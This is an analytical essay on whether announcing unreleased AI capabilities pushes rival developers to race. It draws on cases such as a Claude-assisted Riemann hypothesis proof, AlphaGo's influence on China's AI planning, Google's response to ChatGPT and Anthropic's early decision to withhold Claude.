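# Race effects of announcing AI capabilities without releasing them

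## What it means to announce an AI capability without releasing it

An AI developer announces a capability without releasing it when it tells the public what a model can do but doesn't let outsiders use the model. The announcement may take the form of a benchmark score, a research paper, a demonstration, or something the model produced. People who work on AI safety and governance disagree about whether such announcements push competing developers to move faster, and about whether a developer that trained powerful models only to study them would avoid that effect.

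On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs step by step, certified the proof one day later. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* points out that mathematicians still lack a version they can read. The formal proof, about 17 million lines long, is public, but Anthropic has not released the model that helped to write it.

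A research director at a competing laboratory who reads the note that weekend would learn that a language model, steered by a skilled mathematician for about six weeks (the figure in Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*), can reach a result that no one had managed to reach before. Because the note is about number theory, she would learn little from it about how Anthropic trained the model or what the training cost. She could move staff and computing power towards mathematics, bring forward a release of her own, shorten a round of safety tests, or carry on as before.

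Decisions to withhold models may become more common. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than anything on sale. Some people at the two companies want to stop releasing new frontier models to the public altogether.

### From silence to published weights

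A *release* lets people outside the developer use a model through a product, an interface for programmers (an API), or a copy of the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that, together with the code, make up a working copy of the model. *Limited access* lets a small set of chosen partners use it. An *announcement* is any public statement or demonstration of what a model can do, whether or not it comes from a press office. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge put his note on his personal website without mentioning it on social media. A rival could learn as much from the note there as from a press release. A *withheld model* is one that the public cannot use but whose abilities outsiders know about.

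*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual ordering of these options, with six levels from "fully closed" to "fully open". The lowest level includes both systems known only to a select group inside the developer and systems the developer has announced but not released, such as Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. This distinction matters little for misuse, since outsiders can't run either kind of system, but it is central to race effects. The scale below therefore separates the two kinds, and it also merges some of the finer steps at the open end.

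| Position | What outsiders have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No knowledge that the model exists | None that outsiders could name at the time |
| Announcement only | Knowledge of what the model does | Imagen and Gopher when their developers presented them; the Claude version behind the Riemann proof |
| Limited access | Use of the model, for a few partners | The larger GPT-2 models during part of 2019 |
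| Public product or API | Use of the model on the developer's terms | ChatGPT; GPT-3 through OpenAI's API |
| Published weights | A working copy | GPT-J; BLOOM |

A model's place on this scale can change. In a *staged release*, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first to allow time to look for harm, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. A leak can also make a model more available than its developer planned. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

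*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between whether a developer has made something available and whether people have the resources and skills to use it. Someone with a laptop can do little with the weights of a very large model. A competing laboratory has the hardware and the engineers, so of all outsiders it can probably get the most from whatever a developer releases. A developer keeps more control by offering an API than by releasing the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea of "structured access", in which the developer provides a capability through an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw permission.

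The scale of access to a model does not measure how much a rival learns. Solaiman distinguishes access to the model from two other things a developer can share: material for judging its risks, such as evaluation results, and material that helps others build their own, such as a technical paper on the training process, training code, configuration settings and training records. A developer can publish the second kind of material and withhold the model. A competitor may therefore learn more from a withheld model with a thorough paper than from a public chatbot with no paper, although the chatbot gives far more access.

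*Study-only development* means training a powerful model to examine it or learn from it, with no intention of releasing it. The term describes the developer's purpose, so a study-only model may be announced or kept secret. Withholding a model from the public is not enough to make its development study-only, because the company may still use it internally. Mills reports that internal deployment is the option under debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

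The most developed proposal for study-only work is *microscope AI*. As *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes it, researchers train a model to predict data they want to understand, using transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internals) during training to check that it is only predicting and not pursuing ends of its own. They then use similar tools to read out what the model has learned about the data, and people act on that knowledge. Supporters expect this to avoid the dangers of deployment because no AI agent ever acts in the world. However, nobody has shown that modelling the world can be cleanly separated from optimising, since a model that can answer "what is the best action here?" seems to need some kind of search for the best action. It is also unclear whether better-informed humans could compete economically with AI agents. According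 to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), existing methods by then allowed some versions of microscope AI, depending on the kind of insight wanted, but most scientists lacked the mix of skills to use them. The Riemann proof is not an instance of microscope AI, because Claude worked on the problem and produced steps of the argument, whereas microscope AI would have required researchers to find the argument inside its weights.

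### When developers are in a race

Developers are in a race, as the term is used here, when each one's payoff depends on being ahead, so that progress by one can change how fast another goes or how careful it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms with capabilities *A₁* and *A₂*. Firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(*αA₁* − *βA₂*), where *α* > *β* > 0, so its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance by equal amounts. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls, and once the leading firm's capability passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Pacing* means holding capability progress to a speed that safety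 work can match.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers an explanation for why a laboratory does not slow down even though it would share in a disaster. In the paper's model, a laboratory that speeds up gets all of its improved chance at the prize but takes into account only its own share of the extra hazard, which is 1/*N* of the total if there are *N* laboratories.

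Both of these models let speed vary and take safety work as given, while other papers focus on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, each of which has a reason to take fewer precautions if that helps it finish first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, 2019) likewise argues that competition could lead companies to invest too little in making their systems safe. A *race effect*, then, is any change in a rival's speed, spending or safety effort that comes from what the rival learns or believes about another developer.

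*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing more narrowly. An actor races only if its decisions are driven mainly by the wish to get there before others, and a race needs a finishing line, which in this case is AI powerful enough to give its owner dominance over everyone else. On that definition, a laboratory that hurries out a mathematics result to impress investors is not racing. In the wider sense, its hurry would still count as a race effect if another laboratory's announcement had caused it. The wider sense seems better for studying the effects of announcements.

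Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where rivals cannot see each other's latest work. The *observation lag* is the time between a developer reaching a capability internally and its rivals learning of it. In the model, this lag ends at deployment, when the capability also begins to earn money. If a developer announces a capability without releasing it, rivals learn of it before it earns any product revenue.

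### Four channels from an announcement to a rival

An announcement could affect a competitor through feasibility, method, resources or perceived position.

Showing *feasibility* requires disclosing the least information. An announcement can serve as an *existence proof*, evidence that something can be done, from which others learn that an attempt is worth funding even if the method stays secret. After 20 November, a laboratory that had judged famous open problems beyond current systems could fund an attempt on one with less fear of wasting the money.

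*Method* covers whatever the announcement reveals about how the developer achieved the capability. These details matter for *replication*, which means building a similar model independently, without access to the original. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, "motivated actors can still replicate results" without the unreleased versions. Alpöge, by contrast, named the 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov that he had built on, which gave readers a way into the mathematics but not a recipe for the model.

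Then there are *resources*: money, staff and prestige tend to follow a striking claim, and competitors may feel that they need one of their own. The Riemann note came out a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, a time when good news could be worth a great deal to the company. (Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false.)

*Perceived position* is a rival's belief about who is ahead and by how much. A laboratory that thought it was level but learns it is behind might drop some of its testing to catch up. Similarly, players who were behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

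Withholding the weights does not close any of these channels completely. It probably narrows the method channel most, because rivals cannot probe a model they cannot access. The channels also do not necessarily make rivals go faster. Investors might move their money away from the laboratory that looks slower, and Fudenberg and Koh cite older economic models in which falling behind can discourage a firm from competing at all. An announcement that convinced a rival it had lost might therefore slow it down.

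### Why cause is hard to show

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states as fact that when competitors announce breakthroughs, others come under pressure to respond with releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. This may well be true, but the order of events cannot establish it, because we would also need to know what the rivals would have done, and when, without the announcement.

The Riemann hypothesis provides an unusually clear example. On the day Alpöge posted his note, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of his own. He had worked on it for almost 12 years, without AI and by a completely different approach, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* His work was plainly not a response to Alpöge's, although the dates alone might suggest it was. But if Alpöge's note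 came first, it could have prompted Masullo to release his proof that day, since he himself said that the paper was in no state for dissemination. So even here, with the history in the open, an observer can rule out an effect on the research and still not know whether there was an effect on the release date.

For companies, this history is mostly hidden from the public. A few days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and Google also released new models. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so Kimi K3's release cannot have caused Anthropic to train Opus 5, though it might have affected the launch date. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes speculation that American laboratories hold finished models in reserve to respond to such releases. It finds the sequence consistent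 with that idea but finds no public evidence to confirm it. Kimi K3 was a full release, and an announcement alone would leave even less evidence of its effect on competitors.

A developer may also announce early because it suspects a competitor is close to the same result. When the competitor's result arrives a month later, it will look like a reaction to the announcement. Better evidence of a reaction would be a dated record showing that a rival changed its budget, hiring target or testing schedule after the announcement, and why, but companies seldom publish such records.

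One view is that an announcement alone is enough to speed up rivals. Another is that released products drive the race. A third is that developers should make withheld capabilities public because secrecy has its own dangers. The evidence bears on four disputed questions: how much rivals can rebuild from a paper or a demonstration, whether they sped up after the prominent announcements of 2026, whether knowing a rival's position increases or reduces risk, and whether a developer that only studies its models can stay out of the race.

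## The view that an announcement alone speeds up rivals

On this view, news of a model's capabilities is enough to make competitors hurry, even if they can't use the model. A developer that withholds a model but publishes its scores has dealt with misuse but done little about the race. A cautious developer therefore has to disclose less as well as withhold the model.

The reasoning goes back at least to *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An exaggerated benchmark claim could also start a race, but it would fall outside his definition. Three of his categories are useful here. To see how they differ, suppose a developer reports that a model it won't release solves 80% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and that the best public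 model solves 20%.

An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. He adds that just showing that a bomb is possible can help someone else build one, so an existence proof can be an idea hazard by his definition. In the invented case, the idea is that a score of 80% is now achievable.

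A *data hazard* is a risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a weapon. A score announced by itself contains almost no such data, though an accompanying paper on how the model was trained might contain a lot.

An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless possibilities to search through and benefits greatly from learning which are worth pursuing. For example, a competing laboratory may have known for a year that a certain training method might help with mathematics, and that thirty others might help with other things. After a rival announces a mathematical capability, the laboratory would make mathematics its first priority.

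Withholding the model does nothing about the idea hazard or the attention hazard.

### The argument for quiet

Bostrom also gives a reason a leader might not hurry, using the example of a country with a large lead in military technology. Secrets may leak faster as the lead grows, and the country may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If so, introducing new generations faster gives both the country and its rival more destructive weapons sooner, without lengthening the lead. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might then prefer the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. Bostrom offers this as a possibility, not a finding about real arms races.

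Applied to AI, the argument treats an announcement as a leak that the leader makes on purpose. Part of a laboratory's lead consists in knowing that the next step works, and by publishing a score it gives that part away. Silence lengthens the observation lag. (Whether rivals who are kept in the dark behave more safely is a separate question, on which formal models of races have something to say.)

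An announcement can also speed up rivals by hurting their pride. Bostrom describes the Apollo programme as a direct response to the embarrassment that the Soviet satellite Sputnik 1 caused the United States. On that account, the launch spurred the Americans because it challenged their claim to be ahead, and they did not need to learn anything technical from it.

Conspicuous secrecy can also alert rivals. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. A developer that says it has a model too dangerous to show has made an announcement, and perhaps a more exciting one than a table of scores. Keeping quiet would mean giving no scores, previews or hints. Bostrom also mentions the milder option of investing less in finding out and spreading certain kinds of information. For a laboratory, that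 could mean not training the model at all.

Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, since ignorance has its own, often greater, dangers. Anyone who cites his paper to argue for keeping AI capabilities quiet has to show that news of them is one of the exceptions.

### What forecasters told OpenAI

OpenAI looked for evidence on this before it launched GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, has a short section on "acceleration risk", which covers racing that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and the earlier arrival of advanced AI.

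OpenAI recruited forecasters, whom it considered experts because of their record in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, communications strategy and method of commercialisation, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that a further six-month delay would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter communications strategy than the one used for GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, citing acceleration as one reason, but it did not wait the further six months.

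Only the second prediction supports the case for keeping quiet. Forecasters with good track records thought that how OpenAI talked about the model would matter, separately from when it launched. But this is a forecast rather than a measurement, and it concerns a model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI gave the direction of the predicted effects but not their size, and it didn't name the indicators, so outsiders can't check the predictions against what happened later. It described its approach to forecasting acceleration as still experimental.

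OpenAI also cautioned that, judging from recent deployments, quiet communications can have a limited effect, in particular "when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT, which it had released less than four months earlier, is an obvious candidate. The word "accessible" seems important because when people can try a new ability themselves, they spread the news whatever the developer does. A withheld model has no public users, so apart from leaks, rivals hear about it mostly from the developer. The caveat is therefore a serious problem for quiet product launches, but probably a smaller one for staying quiet about withheld models. This is an inference from OpenAI's wording, and the forecasters' questions were about a deployment.

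A separate evaluation of GPT-4's effect on international stability gives this view less support. OpenAI concluded that the model's most likely international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. That demand probably depends on people seeing a product they want. OpenAI's list of other factors that could speed up development included government innovation policies and the tacit knowledge scientists pass to one another, which can spread without an announcement.

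### AlphaGo and China's plans for AI

China's response to AlphaGo is the best-known example of a country reacting to an AI system it could not buy. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google, built the program to play the board game Go and never offered it as a product. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's top players. According to Quartz, people in 2014 had not expected a machine to reach this level for another decade. Gabriele de Seta writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the games online and that the match spurred the South Korean government to invest 1 trillion won in AI research. By the end of the month, Fortune (2016) had relayed a Shanghai newspaper's report of a Chinese challenge to AlphaGo.

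In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the best human player, at a tournament in China. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry producing 1 trillion yuan a year (about $150 billion).

The evidence that the Go defeats led to China's AI plan is mainly testimony. Two professors who had advised on the plan told the *New York Times* that the defeats had influenced it. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that they called AlphaGo's mastery of the game a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. The professors are unnamed, and the accounts in Quartz and in Ding's report both come from the same newspaper article, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is still better than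 the evidence for most supposed race effects, because it comes from people who took part in the planning.

Writers further from the events give the same account. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China learned from AlphaGo that AI would be critical to economic and military power and that it was behind. Kai-Fu Lee, an entrepreneur and investor, also writes of a Sputnik moment, but an introduction to his account ties it to the match against Ke Jie. The government had added AI to its major science projects three months before that match, so the match could not have started the planning.

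China had begun planning for AI before either match. In July 2015, eight months before the Lee Sedol match, the State Council issued guidelines for "Internet Plus", a programme to spread internet technology through the economy. The eleventh item on its list of actions was artificial intelligence. In DigiChina's translation, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan*, the item calls for computing clusters to support very large-scale deep learning and for Chinese companies that lead the world in AI.

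A three-year plan for AI followed in May 2016, two months after the match. Its opening lines give its purpose as carrying out the 2015 guidelines, and the English version, CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, does not mention AlphaGo, although the timing makes the plan look like a reaction to the match. The plan set the goal of reaching international parity in AI by 2018, with a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion). MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reported in 2017 that the government had pledged to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018. The similar figures suggest that the pledge may have been this market target, not a budget. In 2017 the State Council named the three-year plan among the foundations it was building on, as DigiChina's *Full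 Translation* (2017) shows.

China also had domestic motives. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) described the July plan as a product of central planning, aimed largely at problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. It also attributed the plan partly to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant.

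Ding's chronology of the funding may contain the most informative detail. In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the government announced 15 science and technology "megaprojects" to run until 2030, a status that brings substantial money. AI was not among them, but the government added it as the sixteenth in February 2017. That month, China's economic planning agency said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu, which Quartz thought was clearly modelled on DeepMind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise dates the top leadership's close attention to AI from 2017.

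China was already planning for AI before AlphaGo, and four months after the match AI was still not on its list of megaprojects. Between the summer of 2016 and the following February, the state changed AI's rank among its priorities and the money attached to it. AlphaGo probably contributed to that change, if the two professors are right. American AI strategy may have contributed too, since Ding finds evidence that Chinese planners used it as a reference point for their own. If AlphaGo raised the priority of existing plans, that was a race effect, though a smaller one than the phrase "Sputnik moment" suggests.

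This case is also hard to generalise from. People have played Go in China for thousands of years, and few benchmark scores will attract 280 million viewers. DeepMind had also published a paper on AlphaGo's method in January 2016, so we can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the technical details. Leaders' sense of whether their country is ahead or behind may still matter in other cases. The Carnegie Endowment describes a recurring pattern in which China's leaders turn to technology for growth when they feel behind and tighten ideological control when they feel strong. Its example of feeling behind is the period after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but ChatGPT was a product people could use, not just an announcement.

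The Chinese plan then prompted a reaction in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China back to the plan's publication in 2017. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a think tank, responded with a sponsored article that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The plan stated intentions and included no new model, so it is an even purer case of news without a release. However, American technology companies also had their own reason to talk about a race, because it helped them resist regulation. Transformer gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the Senate in 2018.

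### Expecting a result and seeing it

The main objection to this view is that capable rivals expected these results anyway. Researchers at competing laboratories read the same papers and watch the same trends. If a laboratory already expects models to reach a certain score by the spring, it learns little when a competitor reports that score in the winter. Work that looks like a reaction to the announcement may therefore have already been under way. The rapid replications of GPT-2 raise the same possibility.

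People who hold this view can reply that a competitor's announcement can secure funding for a project that researchers already expected to succeed, because the people who expect the result often do not control the budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs $100 million and success would be worth $200 million, so the attempt is worth funding if the chance of success is above 50%. The laboratory's researchers put the chance at 70%. The board knows that researchers tend to believe in their own projects, so it puts the chance at 40%. That makes the expected return $80 million, and the board refuses. When a competitor announces that it has succeeded, the researchers and the board both raise their estimates to 80%. The board now expects a return of $160 million and funds the project.

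In the same example, the reply fails if the board had put the chance of success at 60% from the start, because it would have funded the project already and the announcement would have changed nothing. A laboratory that spends all the computing power it can get on larger models is in roughly this position. Proof that a project can work would free little extra money there, although the laboratory might still move some of its effort from one problem to another. The announcement can also reduce what success is worth. If coming second is worth only $120 million, the expected return at 80% is $96 million and the board refuses again. Such a drop seems likely for famous open problems in mathematics, where the first solver gets most of the credit.

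The case that an announcement alone speeds up rivals is strongest when the result is surprising and the audience is outside the field, such as governments, boards and investors. AlphaGo met both conditions. It won about a decade earlier than expected, and the people who could add AI to the list of megaprojects were officials, not researchers. An announcement should speed up rivals much less when it reports a score a few points above the previous record to researchers who had predicted it.

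If the reply is right, a developer that stays quiet also gives up funding that a more vocal competitor can raise, because an announcement that persuades a rival's board would persuade the developer's own investors too.

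## The view that released products drive the race

On this view, news of a withheld model rarely makes competing developers hurry, because the model takes none of their customers. A released product can win users within days and revenue soon after, and it may threaten a rival's existing business. Pierce writes in *The AI Race Accelerated by ChatGPT's Launch and Industry Competition* that OpenAI brought the best AI out of the research laboratories when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that other companies then felt they had to catch up quickly. If this view is right, a cautious developer can publish a model's scores without speeding up the race much, as long as it doesn't release the model.

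The argument is clearest for a company with an established business to protect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search company earns $100 billion a year, and that a chatbot would bring in $20 billion but draw $30 billion away from search. Launching the chatbot would reduce the company's revenue to $90 billion, so it doesn't release it. Then a competitor launches one. Search revenue falls to $70 billion whatever the company does, but launching its own chatbot would win back $10 billion, so the company now has a reason to launch. If the competitor had only published a paper, search would still earn $100 billion, and the company would have no reason to launch unless it took the paper as a sign that a product was coming.

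### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google described LaMDA, a language model built for dialogue, in 2021, well before ChatGPT. In 2022 it followed with PaLM, a larger general-purpose language model, and the image generator Imagen. It released none of them as a public product at the time. Google Research cited the risk of misuse as a reason for withholding Imagen, and the paper that introduced the model, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), also cites problems in the training data.

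There are no well-known reports of a rival reorganising in response to any of the three. Lack of publicity can't explain this, at least for LaMDA. In 2022 Google fired an engineer who had posted a conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious (Fortune, 2023), and the episode made LaMDA known far outside the field.

Google reacted within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, a senior AI researcher at Google, replied that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a small startup's, so Google was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot relayed. Later that month, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned to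 work on competing AI products* reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups, and that Google was moving staff to AI products before a conference in May. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help.

Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. At the Bing launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "The race starts today." According to an article on Pollack Media's site, Google seemed to have rushed Bard out. The Decoder, drawing on Bloomberg, later reported dozens of Google initiatives to put generative AI into products.

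Most accounts of the "code red" repeat the same *New York Times* report, so they add little to one another. The launch of Bard is publicly documented, and it supports this view more than the accounts of internal alarm do, because Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google had already built such a system, so it didn't need ChatGPT to learn that one was feasible or how to build it. Google learned from ChatGPT that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, which it couldn't have learned from a benchmark score. ChatGPT also threatened Google's search business, and Android Authority noted that Google's own chatbot could eat into its advertising, much as in the invented example.

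Three years later, in December 2025, the positions were reversed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent his staff a "code red" memo as Google's Gemini gained ground. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and had to keep subscription revenue growing to satisfy investors. Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week. OpenAI can't have trained a model from scratch in that time, so the memo is clearer evidence of pressure on launches and staff priorities than of faster research.

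### Differences other than release

The comparison between Google's withheld models and ChatGPT is weaker than it looks because different companies were reacting. Google made the announcements in 2021, then came under threat from ChatGPT in 2022. Few firms had as much to lose from a chatbot as Google, which owned the leading search engine. OpenAI had no search business for LaMDA to threaten, and as a small private company it could have changed its plans in 2021 without the press finding out. A better comparison would be OpenAI announcing ChatGPT without releasing it, but that never happened.

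Besides being released, ChatGPT was easy to use. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, through its API since 2020, but using it took some technical effort, whereas anyone with a web browser could type a question into ChatGPT. No competitor is famous for having declared an emergency over GPT-3. ChatGPT's own makers did not consider it a great advance. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." This suggests that ChatGPT worried rivals largely because it was easy to use and reached a large audience, and that a released product nobody adopts may worry them as little as a paper does.

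Timing also complicates the comparison between LaMDA and ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out about eighteen months after Google first described LaMDA. By then, language models had improved and public interest in image generators had surged, so an announcement in November 2022 might have had a stronger effect than LaMDA's had in 2021. Companies may also take a year or more to respond to a research result, so some of their releases in 2022 and 2023 may have been responses to earlier announcements.

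OpenAI and Google competed for attention with image generators before most people could use them, a small example of rivalry before there were mass products. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and opened it to a limited number of testers. Google presented Imagen the next month, and The Decoder described it as competition for DALL-E 2. Google must have begun work on Imagen before April, so DALL-E 2 can at most have affected when and how Google presented it.

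### Anthropic holds back Claude

Before ChatGPT existed, Anthropic acted on the belief that releases speed up the race. The company says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. Claude launched publicly in March 2023, the same month Anthropic published this account.

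Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reason more bluntly on a podcast in February 2026. As NDTV quotes him, the company worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After another company released a model, Anthropic considered the race started and released its own. Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

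The episode is good evidence of what Anthropic believed. A 2023 CSET report on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable recommends costly signals, meaning statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. Giving up a likely market lead is more convincing than a statement of concern. But restraint can reassure competitors only if they know about it, and Anthropic's own account appeared when the race was well under way.

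Anthropic's behaviour also fits the view that announcements alone speed up rivals. In the 2023 document, the company says that it generally does not publish research that makes AI more capable, and that it aims to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even without publishing anything. It would have had less need for either policy if it thought only released products sped up rivals.

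Whether holding Claude back changed the outcome is much less certain. Five to eight months passed between the spring of 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT, and Anthropic would have needed part of that time to turn a research model into a product. Holding Claude back could therefore have delayed the race by about "a few months" at most. Even that delay would have required that a chatbot from Anthropic, then a little-known company, would have alarmed Google about as much as ChatGPT did, and that Claude's existence did not lead OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner.

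The second condition may not hold. Some commentators have speculated that people at OpenAI heard about Claude, or saw it demonstrated, and hurried ChatGPT as a result. If they did, news of a withheld model helped cause the release that set off the race. Amodei's estimate depends on this guess being wrong, and he is not a neutral judge of his own company's decision.

By waiting, Anthropic also let other companies determine when the race began. It began when one capable company was willing to release a product, and the others could not prevent that by holding back their own.

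### How much money is at stake

Anthropic thinks it gave up the consumer lead, but this did not keep it behind OpenAI permanently. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning more, partly thanks to its coding tool.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
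|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Annualised revenue | About $81 billion (31 October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly or wholly for computing | $900.9 billion | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |

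The quarterly revenue and growth figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The losses come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). For the last two measures, Anthropic's figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report.

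Sales on this scale can rise or stall with a single model. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then hardly grew for two months. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. Hindustan Times reports that annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies a shortfall of roughly $12 billion a year. Investors grew more worried. OpenAI was already preparing models for newer markets such as cybersecurity. With commitments as large as those in the table, neither company can easily skip a few rounds of releases while a competitor takes its customers.

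These figures show that the incentive is large, but they don't measure how much faster either company has moved because of it. Money from investors matters too. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November (the match with its annualised revenue is a coincidence), nearly five times what it earned in the third quarter. Investors were paying for what they expected Anthropic to earn later, and a striking result from a withheld model can change those expectations before the model brings in any revenue.

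Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon can be read as evidence for or against this view. On 30 September 2026, Google announced the model for selected cybersecurity partners, with no date for public release. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, a Reuters report, says that Google had fallen behind because Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models during its delays. That supports the view that released products determine who is ahead. But Google also published scores comparing Argon with its rivals' best models, which suggests it expected the scores alone to influence someone.

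### Imitations before the mass race

Before ChatGPT, withheld models prompted other people to act, which should not have happened if only products mattered. Researchers built open imitations of GPT-2 and of early image generators, and AlphaGo led South Korea to put public money into AI.

Defenders of the product view reply that these efforts were small compared with what came later. They contrast a few groups copying a language model with Google reassigning whole departments, and say the mass race began only when companies had customers to win or lose. They seem right about the size of the efforts. Their argument about causes is weaker, because people who learned to build models by imitating withheld ones were ready to make products when a market appeared. The product view also doesn't explain the reaction to AlphaGo, since the governments that reacted had no customers to lose, so it explains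 the behavior of companies better than that of states.

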